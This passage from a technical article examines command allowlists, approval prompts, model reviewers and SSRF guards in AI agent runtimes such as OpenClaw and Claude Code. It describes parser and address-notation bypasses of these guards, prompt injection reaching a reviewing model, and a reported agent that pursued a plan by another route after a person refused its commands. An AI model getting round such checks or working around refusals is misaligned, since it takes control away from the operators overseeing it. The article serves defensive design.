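According to its documentation, OpenClaw 2026.6.9 allows bare names again, but the entry `rg` matches only if the command also uses the bare name and the shell finds the program through `PATH`. A command that gives the path to a copy of `rg` in the project folder does not match. The same entry works on machines that keep `rg` in different places, but an agent that can write to any folder in `PATH` can put a different program there under the approved name. An entry that gives the full path to a program in a folder the agent cannot change is safer.

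Even a full path identifies only a file's location, and the file's contents can change. Metere's gate relies on file permissions to stop the job's account from replacing an approved program. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that also records a cryptographic hash of a program specified by path, so it can detect changes to the file. A hash is more exact, but ordinary software updates change it too, and someone then has to review the new version.

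Environment variables can change what an unmodified program does by selecting its libraries, its configuration file or a helper program. When a command explicitly starts a shell and gives it text to run, OpenClaw accepts only a few variables set for that request, mainly those for language, colour and terminal type. Li's guard, ShellPlan, applies a similar restriction to variables set within a command, but trusts those the runtime has inherited. An operator should therefore start the runtime from a clean environment.

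Repairing the known mistakes left at least one more in OpenClaw's parser, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-53866* (2026) described in June. It could let a command passed to a shell as text skip the allowlist check. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the line-continuation, BusyBox and abbreviation flaws to the same cause, which is that OpenClaw matched strings when the security decision depended on what they meant at run time. They recommend a guard that either interprets commands as the shell does or avoids the shell altogether.

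### Rules for safe binaries

Whether a command is safe depends on its options as well as the program it runs. A tool that normally displays text may have an option that writes a file or starts another program. The guard therefore needs rules for each tool's options, and it has to parse the arguments the same way the tool does.

By default, OpenClaw treats `cut`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc` as safe binaries. It accepts them only from `/bin` and `/usr/bin` unless the operator adds other folders. It rejects file names, arguments that look like paths, and options that would open files. The developer's `grep` command would need an ordinary allowlist entry, because `grep` is not on the default list and the command names a file.

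An operator can add `grep` as a safe binary, but the search phrase must then follow the `-e` option, because without it a word could be either the phrase or a file name, depending on its position. For other programs, the operator can define a profile that limits the number of arguments and names the options that take a value. OpenClaw advises against adding an interpreter or any other program that can execute code.

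OpenClaw makes this check without testing whether a file exists, because otherwise a caller could learn which files exist by seeing which requests the guard allows. So the guard rejects some harmless words that only look like paths.

ShellPlan is stricter. Li specified the permitted options and number of arguments for each of 20 common tools, and ShellPlan requires approval for everything else. An earlier prototype without these specifications allowed 32 of 55 test commands in which a permitted tool wrote a file or started another program. Better parsing would not have stopped those commands, because the prototype had no second parse of the shell command that could go wrong.

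Such specifications are slow to write and easy to get wrong. A common mistake is misjudging whether an option takes the next word as its value, which makes the guard treat a value as a file or a file as a value. Li found nine mismatches of this kind in the first round of checks and none among 1,213 options in the last. This result applies only to the tool versions Li tested, so the specifications need to be checked again after an update.

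### Running the checked arguments without a shell

The most direct way to prevent the approval check and the shell from interpreting a command differently is to interpret it only once. The runtime parses the command into an argument list, checks that list and passes the same list to the operating system. No shell receives the text, so wildcards and semicolons inside an argument have no special meaning.

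OpenClaw moved towards this design after another launcher flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026), the guard worked out which program a launcher would start, but the runtime then ran the original command. The launcher could interpret its arguments differently from the guard and start another program. Since version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw has planned the argument list first, checked it and then used it to run the command, though in some cases it still rebuilds a shell command from the plan. It also blocks launcher options that would change how the text after them is interpreted.

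With direct execution, programmers lose the shell's pipes, wildcards, variables and redirections, which they use constantly. ShellPlan restores many of these features without starting a shell. It converts a limited part of the Bash language into a plan, checks the plan, expands variables and wildcards itself, and checks the final arguments again before starting each program.

Li tested ShellPlan with ten models on nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks. The table gives the combined results. The model judge was a separate language model that reviewed commands.

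| Guard | Successful attacks out of 90 | Harmless tasks completed out of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Model judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Nobody was available to approve commands in this experiment, so any command ShellPlan asked about was refused. With a developer present, fewer tasks would fail, but the developer would have to answer more prompts. Four of the harmless tasks also deliberately included requests for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. The six most capable models still completed 56 of their 60 harmless tasks, often by rewriting a refused command, while the four smaller models completed 18 of 40. A strict guard is therefore less disruptive when the model can adapt to a refusal.

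Commands recorded from earlier agent runs give a better idea of how often ShellPlan would refuse read-only steps in everyday use. In one collection, it accepted 343 of 456 such steps. In another, it accepted none of 108, because every command began with `cd`, which changes the working folder, and ShellPlan did not support it. Two missing commands, `cd` and the line-numbering tool `nl`, caused almost 90% of the refusals across both collections. Li could add them without changing the basic design, though the guard would then also have to keep track of the working folder correctly.

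A replacement for the shell must also produce the right output. ShellPlan matched Bash exactly in all 343 comparisons from the recorded runs, but one accepted command in a separate collection printed different text. The error didn't break any security rule, but a model that relied on the output could have made a wrong decision. Such differences are easier to rule out when the supported language is smaller.

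### Parsing shell text and failing closed

A runtime that keeps the shell can restrict commands to the syntax its parser understands well. OpenClaw's allowlist mode permits chained commands if every part matches the allowlist, but rejects redirections and nested commands. Its macOS app is stricter and treats almost any shell control character as a failure to match, unless the operator has allowlisted the shell itself, which defeats the purpose because a shell can run anything.

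Ben Simon recommends the design of Continue, an open-source coding assistant that evaluates a command in five stages. It splits the text into words as a shell would, asks the user if it finds a variable, and applies the same rules to nested commands. An outer command never receives more permission than the one inside it. Continue also asks the user when a pipe sends text to an interpreter, and it blocks a fixed list of destructive commands even if the user has permitted them. Ben Simon does not consider the design complete, but if the earlier stages leave uncertainty, Continue asks the user instead of silently approving the command.

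The fixed list is useful as a last barrier but poor as the main one. *One Goal, Many Commands* studied 1,709 command denylists and found that a fragile list would need 217 more commands on average to be complete.

Some guards combine strict parsing with a denylist. The checker in *CARE* (2026) denies a command it cannot parse if the text also contains a word it classes as high-risk. This reduces needless refusals, but the rule doesn't cover unparseable commands without such a word. *CARE* also sends doubtful commands to a language model, which lowered the share of harmless commands it blocked from 1.82% to 0.91%. It still cannot analyse some BusyBox commands, because they behave differently from a standard shell.

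Strict parsing is easier to add to an existing runtime than direct execution, and it keeps familiar commands working. However, the shell still parses the command again after the guard does. The guard must interpret every supported feature the same way as the shell, and a new shell version can introduce differences. A runtime that already uses a shell should support little syntax at first and add a feature only when refused commands show that users need it.

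### Giving the model a narrower tool

The model often does not need to write a command. The runtime could instead offer a tool, such as `count_matches`, that takes a phrase and a file. The tool's code would check that the file is in the project folder and then build the argument list for `grep`. It should put the phrase after `-e` and mark the end of the options before the file name, so that `grep` does not treat either value as an option if it begins with a hyphen.

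Jing's gate accepts structured requests of this kind, with a named operation, full paths and typed arguments. It resolves each path to its real location before allowing or blocking the request. Jing also tried the gate on command text, which a separate component first converts into the same structure, marking pipelines and nested commands as undecidable. In a test with 65 commands, 25 had forbidden effects without the gate and none did with it. The gate blocked no harmless commands.

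Jing's gate cannot carry the effect of one statement over to the next, so it cannot account for an earlier command that changes the working folder. It also cannot assess effects outside the file system, such as network requests. A runtime can avoid some of these problems by giving the tool an absolute folder path and refusing operations whose effects it cannot describe.

Narrow tools work best for tasks that recur. Metere cites LARA-HPC, a system for the Fugaku supercomputer that removes shell access and submits only fixed templates that have passed a trial run. A programming agent handles more varied tasks, and someone has to write and maintain a tool for each common one. As with an external policy service, the operator also has to remove or restrict the general shell so the model can't use it instead.

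### Interpreters and test suites

Python, Node.js and other interpreters need separate rules because an interpreter's path reveals almost nothing about what it will do. An allowlist entry for `python3` permits any Python code. Metere's gate evaluates the script or module that the interpreter will run. ShellPlan always requires approval before starting an interpreter, and it treats `awk` and `xargs` the same way because `awk` can execute code and `xargs` can start programs.

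OpenClaw's `strictInlineEval` setting requires approval whenever a command passes code inline to an interpreter, even if the interpreter is on the allowlist, and OpenClaw does not save a permanent approval for such a command. An operator can also use `argPattern` to permit one named script. When OpenClaw ties an approval to one script file, it looks for that file inside some package-manager commands but not inside package scripts in general, so it refuses to run those package scripts under an approval.

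These rules are inconvenient for the work that programmers delegate most often. Running a test suite starts an interpreter that executes code the agent may have just written. In Li's recorded runs, ShellPlan broke none of its read-only rules on commands with a full specification, except for Git's routine updates to its own index. When the policy also permitted the test runner `pytest`, 44 of 398 accepted steps had effects that the policy prohibited, and all 44 were test runs. ShellPlan had identified the program correctly each time, but the project's code determined what the tests did. For such commands, OpenClaw recommends a sandbox or a separate machine, unless the operator is willing to trust everything the interpreter may run.

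## Command approval: asking, deciding and remembering the answer

Once a runtime has identified which programs a command would start, it can use its rules to decide whether to allow the command, or ask a person. Suppose the developer has chosen OpenClaw's "ask" mode and her agent tries to run `bash count.sh`, a short script that prints the number of lines in her meeting notes. Nothing on her allowlist matches, so OpenClaw has to ask her.

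### From the request to the result

According to OpenClaw, the shell tool immediately returns an approval ID, so the agent doesn't wait for the operator's answer. The gateway sends the request to connected operator clients, such as the Control UI and the macOS app. It can also post the request in a chat, where the operator replies with the ID and "allow once", "allow always" or "deny".

OpenClaw accepts answers to the developer's prompt only from listed approvers, even if a whole Telegram group can see it. The person who requested the work does not have to be an approver.

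If she allows the command, OpenClaw runs it and reports the result to the session in a new turn. Its messages about the run include the approval ID, so an operator can trace the run back to the decision. If she refuses, OpenClaw tells the main agent, which can then stop waiting. An unanswered request expires after 30 minutes by default, and OpenClaw treats it as refused.

Refusing a command doesn't necessarily stop an agent from pursuing the plan behind it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests from Codex. The agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. The researchers recommend separate answers for "not this command" and "not this approach". OpenClaw's "deny" covers only the command.

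### Modes, and what happens when nobody can answer

OpenClaw has five modes for commands on a real machine.

| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Refuse | Refuse |
| `allowlist` | Run | Refuse |
| `ask` | Run | Ask a person |
| `auto` | Run | Ask a reviewing model, then a person if necessary |
| `full` | Run | Run |

Older settings, which still work, split the choice in two. One sets which commands may run (`deny`, `allowlist` or `full`), and the other sets when OpenClaw asks (`off`, `on-miss` or `always`). The `ask` mode combines `allowlist` with `on-miss`. With `always`, OpenClaw prompts for every command, even one the developer has permanently allowed.

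These settings exist both in OpenClaw's configuration and in an approvals file on the machine that will run the command, and the stricter setting applies. So loosening only OpenClaw's configuration can't turn off prompts on a machine whose approvals file requires them. This protection works only if an attacker can't change that file.

If OpenClaw needs an answer but cannot reach any client that could show the prompt, it uses a separate fallback setting, which refuses the command by default. An operator can instead let allowlisted commands run, which is useful with `always` because familiar jobs can continue overnight. With `on-miss`, this choice usually changes nothing, since OpenClaw asked only because the command wasn't on the list. The third choice, `full`, runs whatever the agent requests when no client is reachable, for example because the operator's laptop is closed, so it is a poor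 choice for anyone who wants prompts.

### What one approval covers

The developer may answer 20 minutes after the prompt appears, and the script can change in that time. For example, the agent might edit `count.sh` to sort her notes alphabetically instead of counting the lines. The command would still be `bash count.sh`, so a runtime that ties her approval only to the command's text would run the new script, which she had not approved.

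A stronger binding records everything that determines what the command will do. Let v be the argument list, d the working folder, e the environment variables, p the path of the program and f a snapshot of the script. The approval a permits the run r only if it is unused and:

(vᵣ, dᵣ, eᵣ, pᵣ, fᵣ) = (vₐ, dₐ, eₐ, pₐ, fₐ)

Each part prevents a different substitution, as these harmless examples show.

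| Part | What could change if the approval did not cover it |
|---|---|
| Arguments | The script counts the lines in last year's notes. |
| Working folder | Another project's `count.sh` runs. |
| Environment | A variable makes the script read a different file. |
| Program path | A different version of `bash` runs the script. |
| Script snapshot | The script sorts the notes instead of counting them. |

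Before asking the developer to approve a command on a node, OpenClaw prepares a plan, which it stores with the approval. After the developer agrees, it runs the stored plan instead of accepting a new description of the command. If the caller has since changed the command, folder, agent or session, the gateway rejects the run. The snapshot separately protects against a changed file.

The snapshot covers only one file, so the agent could still change a second script that `count.sh` loads. A runtime could close this gap by copying the whole project when it creates the prompt and running the approved command in the copy, but the copy takes time and disk space.

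### Why "always allow" changes the policy

"Allow once" settles one run, but "allow always" adds a rule that also applies to commands nobody has written yet. If Aₖ is the set of commands permitted after k such answers, and Rₖ₊₁ is the set that the next rule matches, then:

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ Rₖ₊₁

The set of permitted commands can only grow unless someone deletes a rule. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 production systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found no principled mechanism for shrinking it.

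The new rule can be much broader than the command in the prompt. An example entry in OpenClaw's documentation records that it came from an "allow always" answer to `rg -n TODO`, which searches files for the word "TODO". The entry matches any program called `rg` in a `bin` folder anywhere under the user's projects folder, with any arguments. An agent can normally write to the projects folder, so it could create its own `rg` there.

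Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex showed a multi-part shell script and offered to stop asking for approval to run `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who accepted would have allowed in-place edits far beyond that file.

Many people write broad rules on purpose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule.

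Expiry limits how long a hasty approval can do harm. Salerno and colleagues note that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish a single approval from a broader one that lasts for the session or longer. OpenClaw's documented format for allowlist entries has no expiry date, so the operator has to remove old entries. Each entry records which command led to the rule and when a command last matched it, and a rule unused for months is an obvious candidate for deletion.

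Operators can also narrow a rule by giving a full path and restricting the arguments. OpenClaw keeps a separate allowlist for each agent, so permission given to one agent doesn't extend to another. It also has an option to automatically allow programs that an installed skill refers to. With this option on, installing a skill can widen the allowlist on every node without a prompt, so it is worth leaving off.

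A runtime should not infer a standing approval rule from repeated approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who approves the same request ten times may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the runtime to approve it automatically from then on.

### How carefully people read prompts

Public reports are the best evidence of how approval fails in practice. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files across 13 runtimes. Confirmed harm appeared in 158 of them, and the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

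Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. Weaknesses in the runtimes were a more common factor, contributing to 218 reports. These counts are not failure rates, because people rarely file a bug report when a prompt prevents an unwanted deletion.

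Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces prompts. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

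In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September, after screening out 380 other submissions. Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, but the difference was not significant.

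Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people review more carefully when they have something concrete to check.

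Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overestimate how careful they are. The answers are more useful for showing which requests get more attention, and 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. The researchers suggest that prompts should state whether an action can be undone, and how, and require stronger confirmation if it can't.

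Deciding in advance might avoid the fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, a second had a model review them, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money.

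The group with rules saw fewer prompts than the group that approved each action, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when prompted. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group.

Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. The two studies differed in both their tasks and their mix of prompts. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones. A runtime that prompts rarely, and mainly about actions worth questioning, may therefore get better answers.

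An organisation that relies on human approval can test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording response times and refusal rates, and planting harmless but incorrect requests to see whether reviewers catch them. The runtime must block these requests even if a reviewer approves them.

### Approving effects after a trial run

Careful reading cannot reveal what the prompt doesn't contain. The command `make clean && make` deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, but the project's Makefile determines which files count as old. The same text can delete a build folder in one project and the source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use this example to introduce Caper, a system that runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

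1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records its system calls and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and reads of secrets.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and releases the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

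The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table gives the results as percentages.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6 | 17.6 | n/a |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
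| YoloFS | 35.3 | 22.5 | n/a |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Caper | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because the same model made both sets of decisions. Without the report, it prevented much of the harm only by blocking most of the harmless commands too. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

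On SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% without approval to 6.7%. Safe completions also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, as the agent more often declined or paused to ask the user. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The container added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the model calls cost about two cents per task.

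Caper cannot undo an effect that leaves the container, such as a sent message, so it has to keep the network off during the trial. That makes it a poor fit for commands whose purpose is to contact a remote service. A program could also detect the trial environment and delay any harmful action until after the trial. Wu and colleagues ran each task once and did not test attackers who adapt to Caper, so the low rate of harm may not hold against someone who knows how it works.

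YoloFS, designed by Zhong and colleagues, lets commands run but holds their file changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It asks the user before allowing sensitive accesses, such as reading a private key, because a read can't be undone. In the designers' own test, agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks, and the changes from the other three stayed in the staging area for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and with fewer interruptions. The 35.3% in the table appears to measure only how well the agent corrects itself, leaving out the user's final review.

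### Approving a plan

A runtime can also ask less often by having the operator approve a whole task at once. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory experiments. Before the agent starts, the operator sees a card listing the sample wells it may use, the objective, the maximum number of injections and the method. Once the operator approves the card, the software checks every submission against it without asking again. If the operator refuses, the plan remains a draft that the agent can revise.

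People seem to engage more with plans than with individual commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some of that gap must come from disagreements about how to do the work rather than about safety, but it shows that users don't accept plans automatically.

Software can enforce the laboratory's plan because it can check a list of wells and a number of injections, but a programming plan such as "tidy up the login code" is too vague to enforce. The developer's plan would have to name the folders the agent may change, the programs it may run and the sites it may contact. The runtime would also have to ask again before letting the agent exceed those limits, or the single approval would in effect permit everything.

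### A second model as the reviewer

OpenClaw's `auto` mode and Claude Code's auto mode both send commands to a model for review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents this as a compromise between a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, and skipping permissions altogether. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

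In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. A person had refused only six of the commands it missed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share to 89.6%. On attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

The much worse result in Caper's test, where 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, doesn't contradict these figures, because Caper's benchmark hid the danger inside a tool, while Anthropic's testers saw commands that were obviously dangerous. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's reviewer with Caper and changed nothing else, harm on those tasks fell to 6.9%. A reviewing model is a good substitute for a tired person reading the same text, but to judge a script or a build it needs evidence of what that script or build does.

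Wang and colleagues object that a model reviewing another model's commands is vulnerable to the same attack. If text on a web page can cause the agent to request a harmful command, it may also cause the reviewing model to allow it. They also point out that none of the 21 systems they examined in April relied on a model alone, but that argument is weaker now that Claude Code uses a reviewing model by default.

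One response is to restrict what the reviewer reads. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output, so text from a hostile page cannot reach it directly. The text can still reach it if the agent copies some into a command, and the reviewer also misses any evidence in the output. Caper's reviewer receives the effects report and shortened tool output, with an instruction to treat them only as evidence. The extra material helps it recognise hidden damage but exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

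The available test of injection provides little evidence about whether the reviewer helps. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attack attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even with approval turned off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

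The reviewer should therefore work within limits it cannot change. In Claude Code, deny rules apply before the reviewer sees a command, and auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code skip the review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A runtime should also limit each of the reviewer's approvals to a single run, because a permanent rule would let one successful injection affect every later session.

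## SSRF protection: controlling where the runtime sends requests

Command approval covers the programs an agent starts, but the runtime also sends network requests itself when the agent fetches a page, opens one in a browser, or attaches an image from the web to a message. SSRF protection controls which destinations these requests may reach.

### What the runtime can reach

The developer's assistant fetches the page of setup notes from the gateway's machine. If the page links to an internal address, its author can't open that link from outside, but the agent might follow it and read the reply. The destinations that most need protection are:

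- Services on loopback, such as databases, development servers and the gateway itself. Many accept requests without a password.
- Devices and websites on the private network. Some trust any machine that can reach them.
- Cloud metadata services. A virtual machine can request information about itself from a fixed address, on most clouds 169.254.169.254, and the reply can include temporary credentials for the cloud account.

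On a cloud server, the metadata service is often the most valuable target because it issues credentials that an attacker can use elsewhere until they expire. The large cloud providers can require a special header or session token with each request, which a tool that only fetches a given URL usually can't send. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) also recommends giving the agent a cloud identity that can only call the model, which would make stolen credentials much less useful.

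To read an internal page, an attacker must make the runtime request it and then get the reply out. According to GitLab, OpenClaw's media feature allowed both before version 2026.2.2, because an attacker who could influence an attachment's address could make OpenClaw download an internal resource and send it out as the attachment. Some requests do harm even if nobody reads the reply, because an internal service may restart or delete something when it receives them.

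### The guard as a procedure

A guard fails if the runtime contacts a different destination from the one the guard approved. The following steps prevent this for a fetch tool and limit what a permitted server can do.

1. Parse the URL once, and use only the parsed parts from then on. If the guard and the network library each parse the text, they may find different host names in it.
2. Accept only the `http` and `https` schemes. With other schemes, the same tool might read a local file.
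3. Look up the host name and collect all its addresses. A check on the name alone would miss an ordinary-looking name that points to an internal server.
4. Classify every address, and refuse the request unless all of them are public. This step protects loopback, the private network and metadata services.
5. Connect to one of the addresses just checked, without looking up the name again. A second lookup could return a different address.
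6. If the reply is a redirect, go back to step 1 with the new URL, up to a fixed number of times. Otherwise a public page could forward the request to an internal one.
7. Remove tokens, passwords and cookies before contacting a different host. Otherwise one server could collect credentials meant for another.
8. Count the bytes as they arrive, and stop at a size limit or a deadline. Otherwise a huge or very slow reply could use up the memory or block the agent.

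The guard should block the request if a lookup fails or the address type is unrecognised. The same rules should cover WebSocket connections, because OpenClaw once let an agent supply the address of the gateway it connected to.

OpenClaw has had flaws at several of these steps. Its extension for Feishu, a workplace chat service, accepted a local file path in place of an image URL and read the file. Step 1 would have stopped this, because a bare path is not a complete URL.

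The optional Microsoft Teams extension lacked step 7. If a server refused a download, the extension could retry with its access token attached. According to GitLab, the extension matched permitted download hosts by the endings of their names, and some of those endings belonged to services shared by many customers. One customer's server could therefore receive a token it had no right to. The fix added a separate list, with a conservative default, of hosts that may receive the token. Keeping the two lists separate is right because a host that supplies a picture rarely needs the token.

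OpenClaw enforced its size limits too late, comparing a reply's length with the limit only after loading the whole reply into memory. Suwansathit and colleagues count seven advisories about resource exhaustion in their February snapshot and trace them to limits that OpenClaw checked after allocating the memory. Reading the length from the reply's header would not be enough, because a server can omit the header or state a false value.

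### One address, several notations

Step 4 is harder than it looks because the same destination can appear in several forms. An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, usually written as four decimal parts. An IPv6 address has 128 bits and can contain an IPv4 address. In the most common format, called IPv4-mapped, the IPv6 address for an IPv4 address v is:

m(v) = 65,535 × 2³² + v

In hexadecimal, the loopback address 127.0.0.1 is 7f, 00, 00 and 01, so its IPv4-mapped IPv6 form ends in `ffff:7f00:1`. The zeros before that can appear in full or be shortened to `::`. OpenClaw's guard missed the full form, which according to GitLab let requests through to loopback, private and link-local addresses, including the link-local address of the metadata service. A guard can avoid this problem by converting each address to a number before comparing it, because every spelling of an address produces the same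 number.

ISATAP, an older method of carrying IPv6 traffic over IPv4 networks, puts the IPv4 address at the end of an IPv6 address whose beginning may look public. A guard that checks only the beginning will miss a private IPv4 address at the end.

A rule for both cases needs a set E(a) of the addresses to check for each address a:

- E(a) = {v} if a is the IPv4-mapped form of v.
- E(a) = {a, v} if a contains v in another known format, such as ISATAP.
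- E(a) = {a} otherwise.

Let R(h) be the addresses that the lookup returns for host h, and let P be the set of public addresses. The guard allows the request only if R(h) is not empty and, for every a in R(h):

E(a) ⊆ P

The table applies this rule to some addresses that a tester could use.

| Result of the lookup | What it refers to | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `8.8.8.8` | A public server | Allow |
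| `127.0.0.1` or `::1` | Loopback | Refuse |
| `10.0.0.5` | The private network | Refuse |
| `169.254.169.254` | The metadata service on most clouds | Refuse |
| `100.64.0.10` | A special-use range, from which Tailscale assigns addresses | Refuse |
| `0.0.0.0` | No particular address, but some systems connect to themselves | Refuse |
| `fd00::5` | A private network that uses IPv6 | Refuse |
| `0:0:0:0:0:ffff:7f00:1` | 127.0.0.1 in IPv4-mapped form | Refuse |
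| `::ffff:8.8.8.8` | A public server in IPv4-mapped form | Allow |
| A public prefix followed by `0:5efe:a00:5` | 10.0.0.5 in ISATAP form | Refuse |
| `8.8.8.8` and `10.0.0.5` together | A name with one public and one private address | Refuse |

The Tailscale row is easy to overlook because many programmers remember the three IPv4 ranges reserved for private networks but forget other special-use ranges. A guard that blocked only the three private ranges would let an agent reach the owner's other devices through Tailscale.

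Suwansathit and colleagues found seven advisories in the February snapshot in which an address got past OpenClaw's SSRF guard, involving IPv4-mapped addresses, ISATAP and special-use ranges. As with OpenClaw's protected settings, an allowlist is safer than a denylist, so the guard should refuse any range it cannot identify as public.

Some legitimate destinations are private, so operators need exceptions. For example, OpenClaw's Tlon extension connects to a chat server whose address the user supplies, and the user may run that server at home. The extension used to send requests to any address it received. An exception for one named server would let the extension work without giving it access to the rest of the home network.

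### When the destination changes after the check

A domain name's owner controls which address a lookup returns and can change it within seconds. Suppose the guard looks up a name, finds a public address and approves the request. If the network library then looks up the name again, it may receive 127.0.0.1 and connect to that. A more complete list of forbidden addresses would not prevent this, because the address the guard checked was public.

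Step 5, which OpenClaw lists among its defences as DNS pinning, removes the second lookup. The runtime has to connect to the stored address but check the server's certificate against the original hostname, because website certificates normally name a host instead of an address. Pinning the address by writing it into the URL breaks this check, and a developer who does this may be tempted to turn certificate checking off.

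Redirects need similar care because many network libraries follow them automatically. A guard wrapped around such a library checks the first URL but not the redirect targets. The developer has to turn off automatic redirects and send each new URL through the whole procedure.

OpenClaw lets an operator block host names for guarded fetches and applies the list to redirects too. It refuses a blocked name before the DNS lookup and before it considers any permission, so an exception for the private network can't unblock the name. The pattern `*.example.com` blocks only subdomains, so an operator who wants to block the whole domain has to list `example.com` as well.

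### A wrong check and a missing check

In the seven classification flaws, OpenClaw called its guard, but the guard returned the wrong result. Another part of the Feishu extension made requests without calling the guard. GitLab lists two such paths. One downloaded media for the agent to send, and the other downloaded images whose addresses appeared in Markdown that the agent was writing into a Feishu document. If the agent copied text from a hostile page into a document, an image address in that text could make the gateway's machine send a request.

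A guard that misclassifies addresses and a feature that never calls the guard need different repairs and different tests. The GitLab advisory on IPv4-mapped addresses lists a single source file as the vulnerable component, so fixing that file protects every feature that uses the guard. The fix doesn't protect the Feishu paths, which need a call to the guard added. Testing the guard against a table of addresses can reveal a misclassification, but it can't reveal features that download files without calling the guard.

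A runtime can make missing checks less likely by giving developers one function for outgoing requests and treating any direct use of the network library as an error. As with the chat adapters' separate sender checks, extensions are the weak point, because their authors may not know the function exists.

### Browsers

A fetch tool makes one request at a time, and the runtime controls each one, but a browser makes many requests the agent did not ask for. A page can load images and scripts, open other windows, send data in the background, or navigate to another address when the agent clicks a button.

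The greatest danger is that the browser opens an internal page. The same-origin policy restricts a page's scripts but not the agent, which can read whatever page the browser has open. A background request to an internal server is normally less useful to an attacker because the page cannot read the reply, although the request may still change something on the server.

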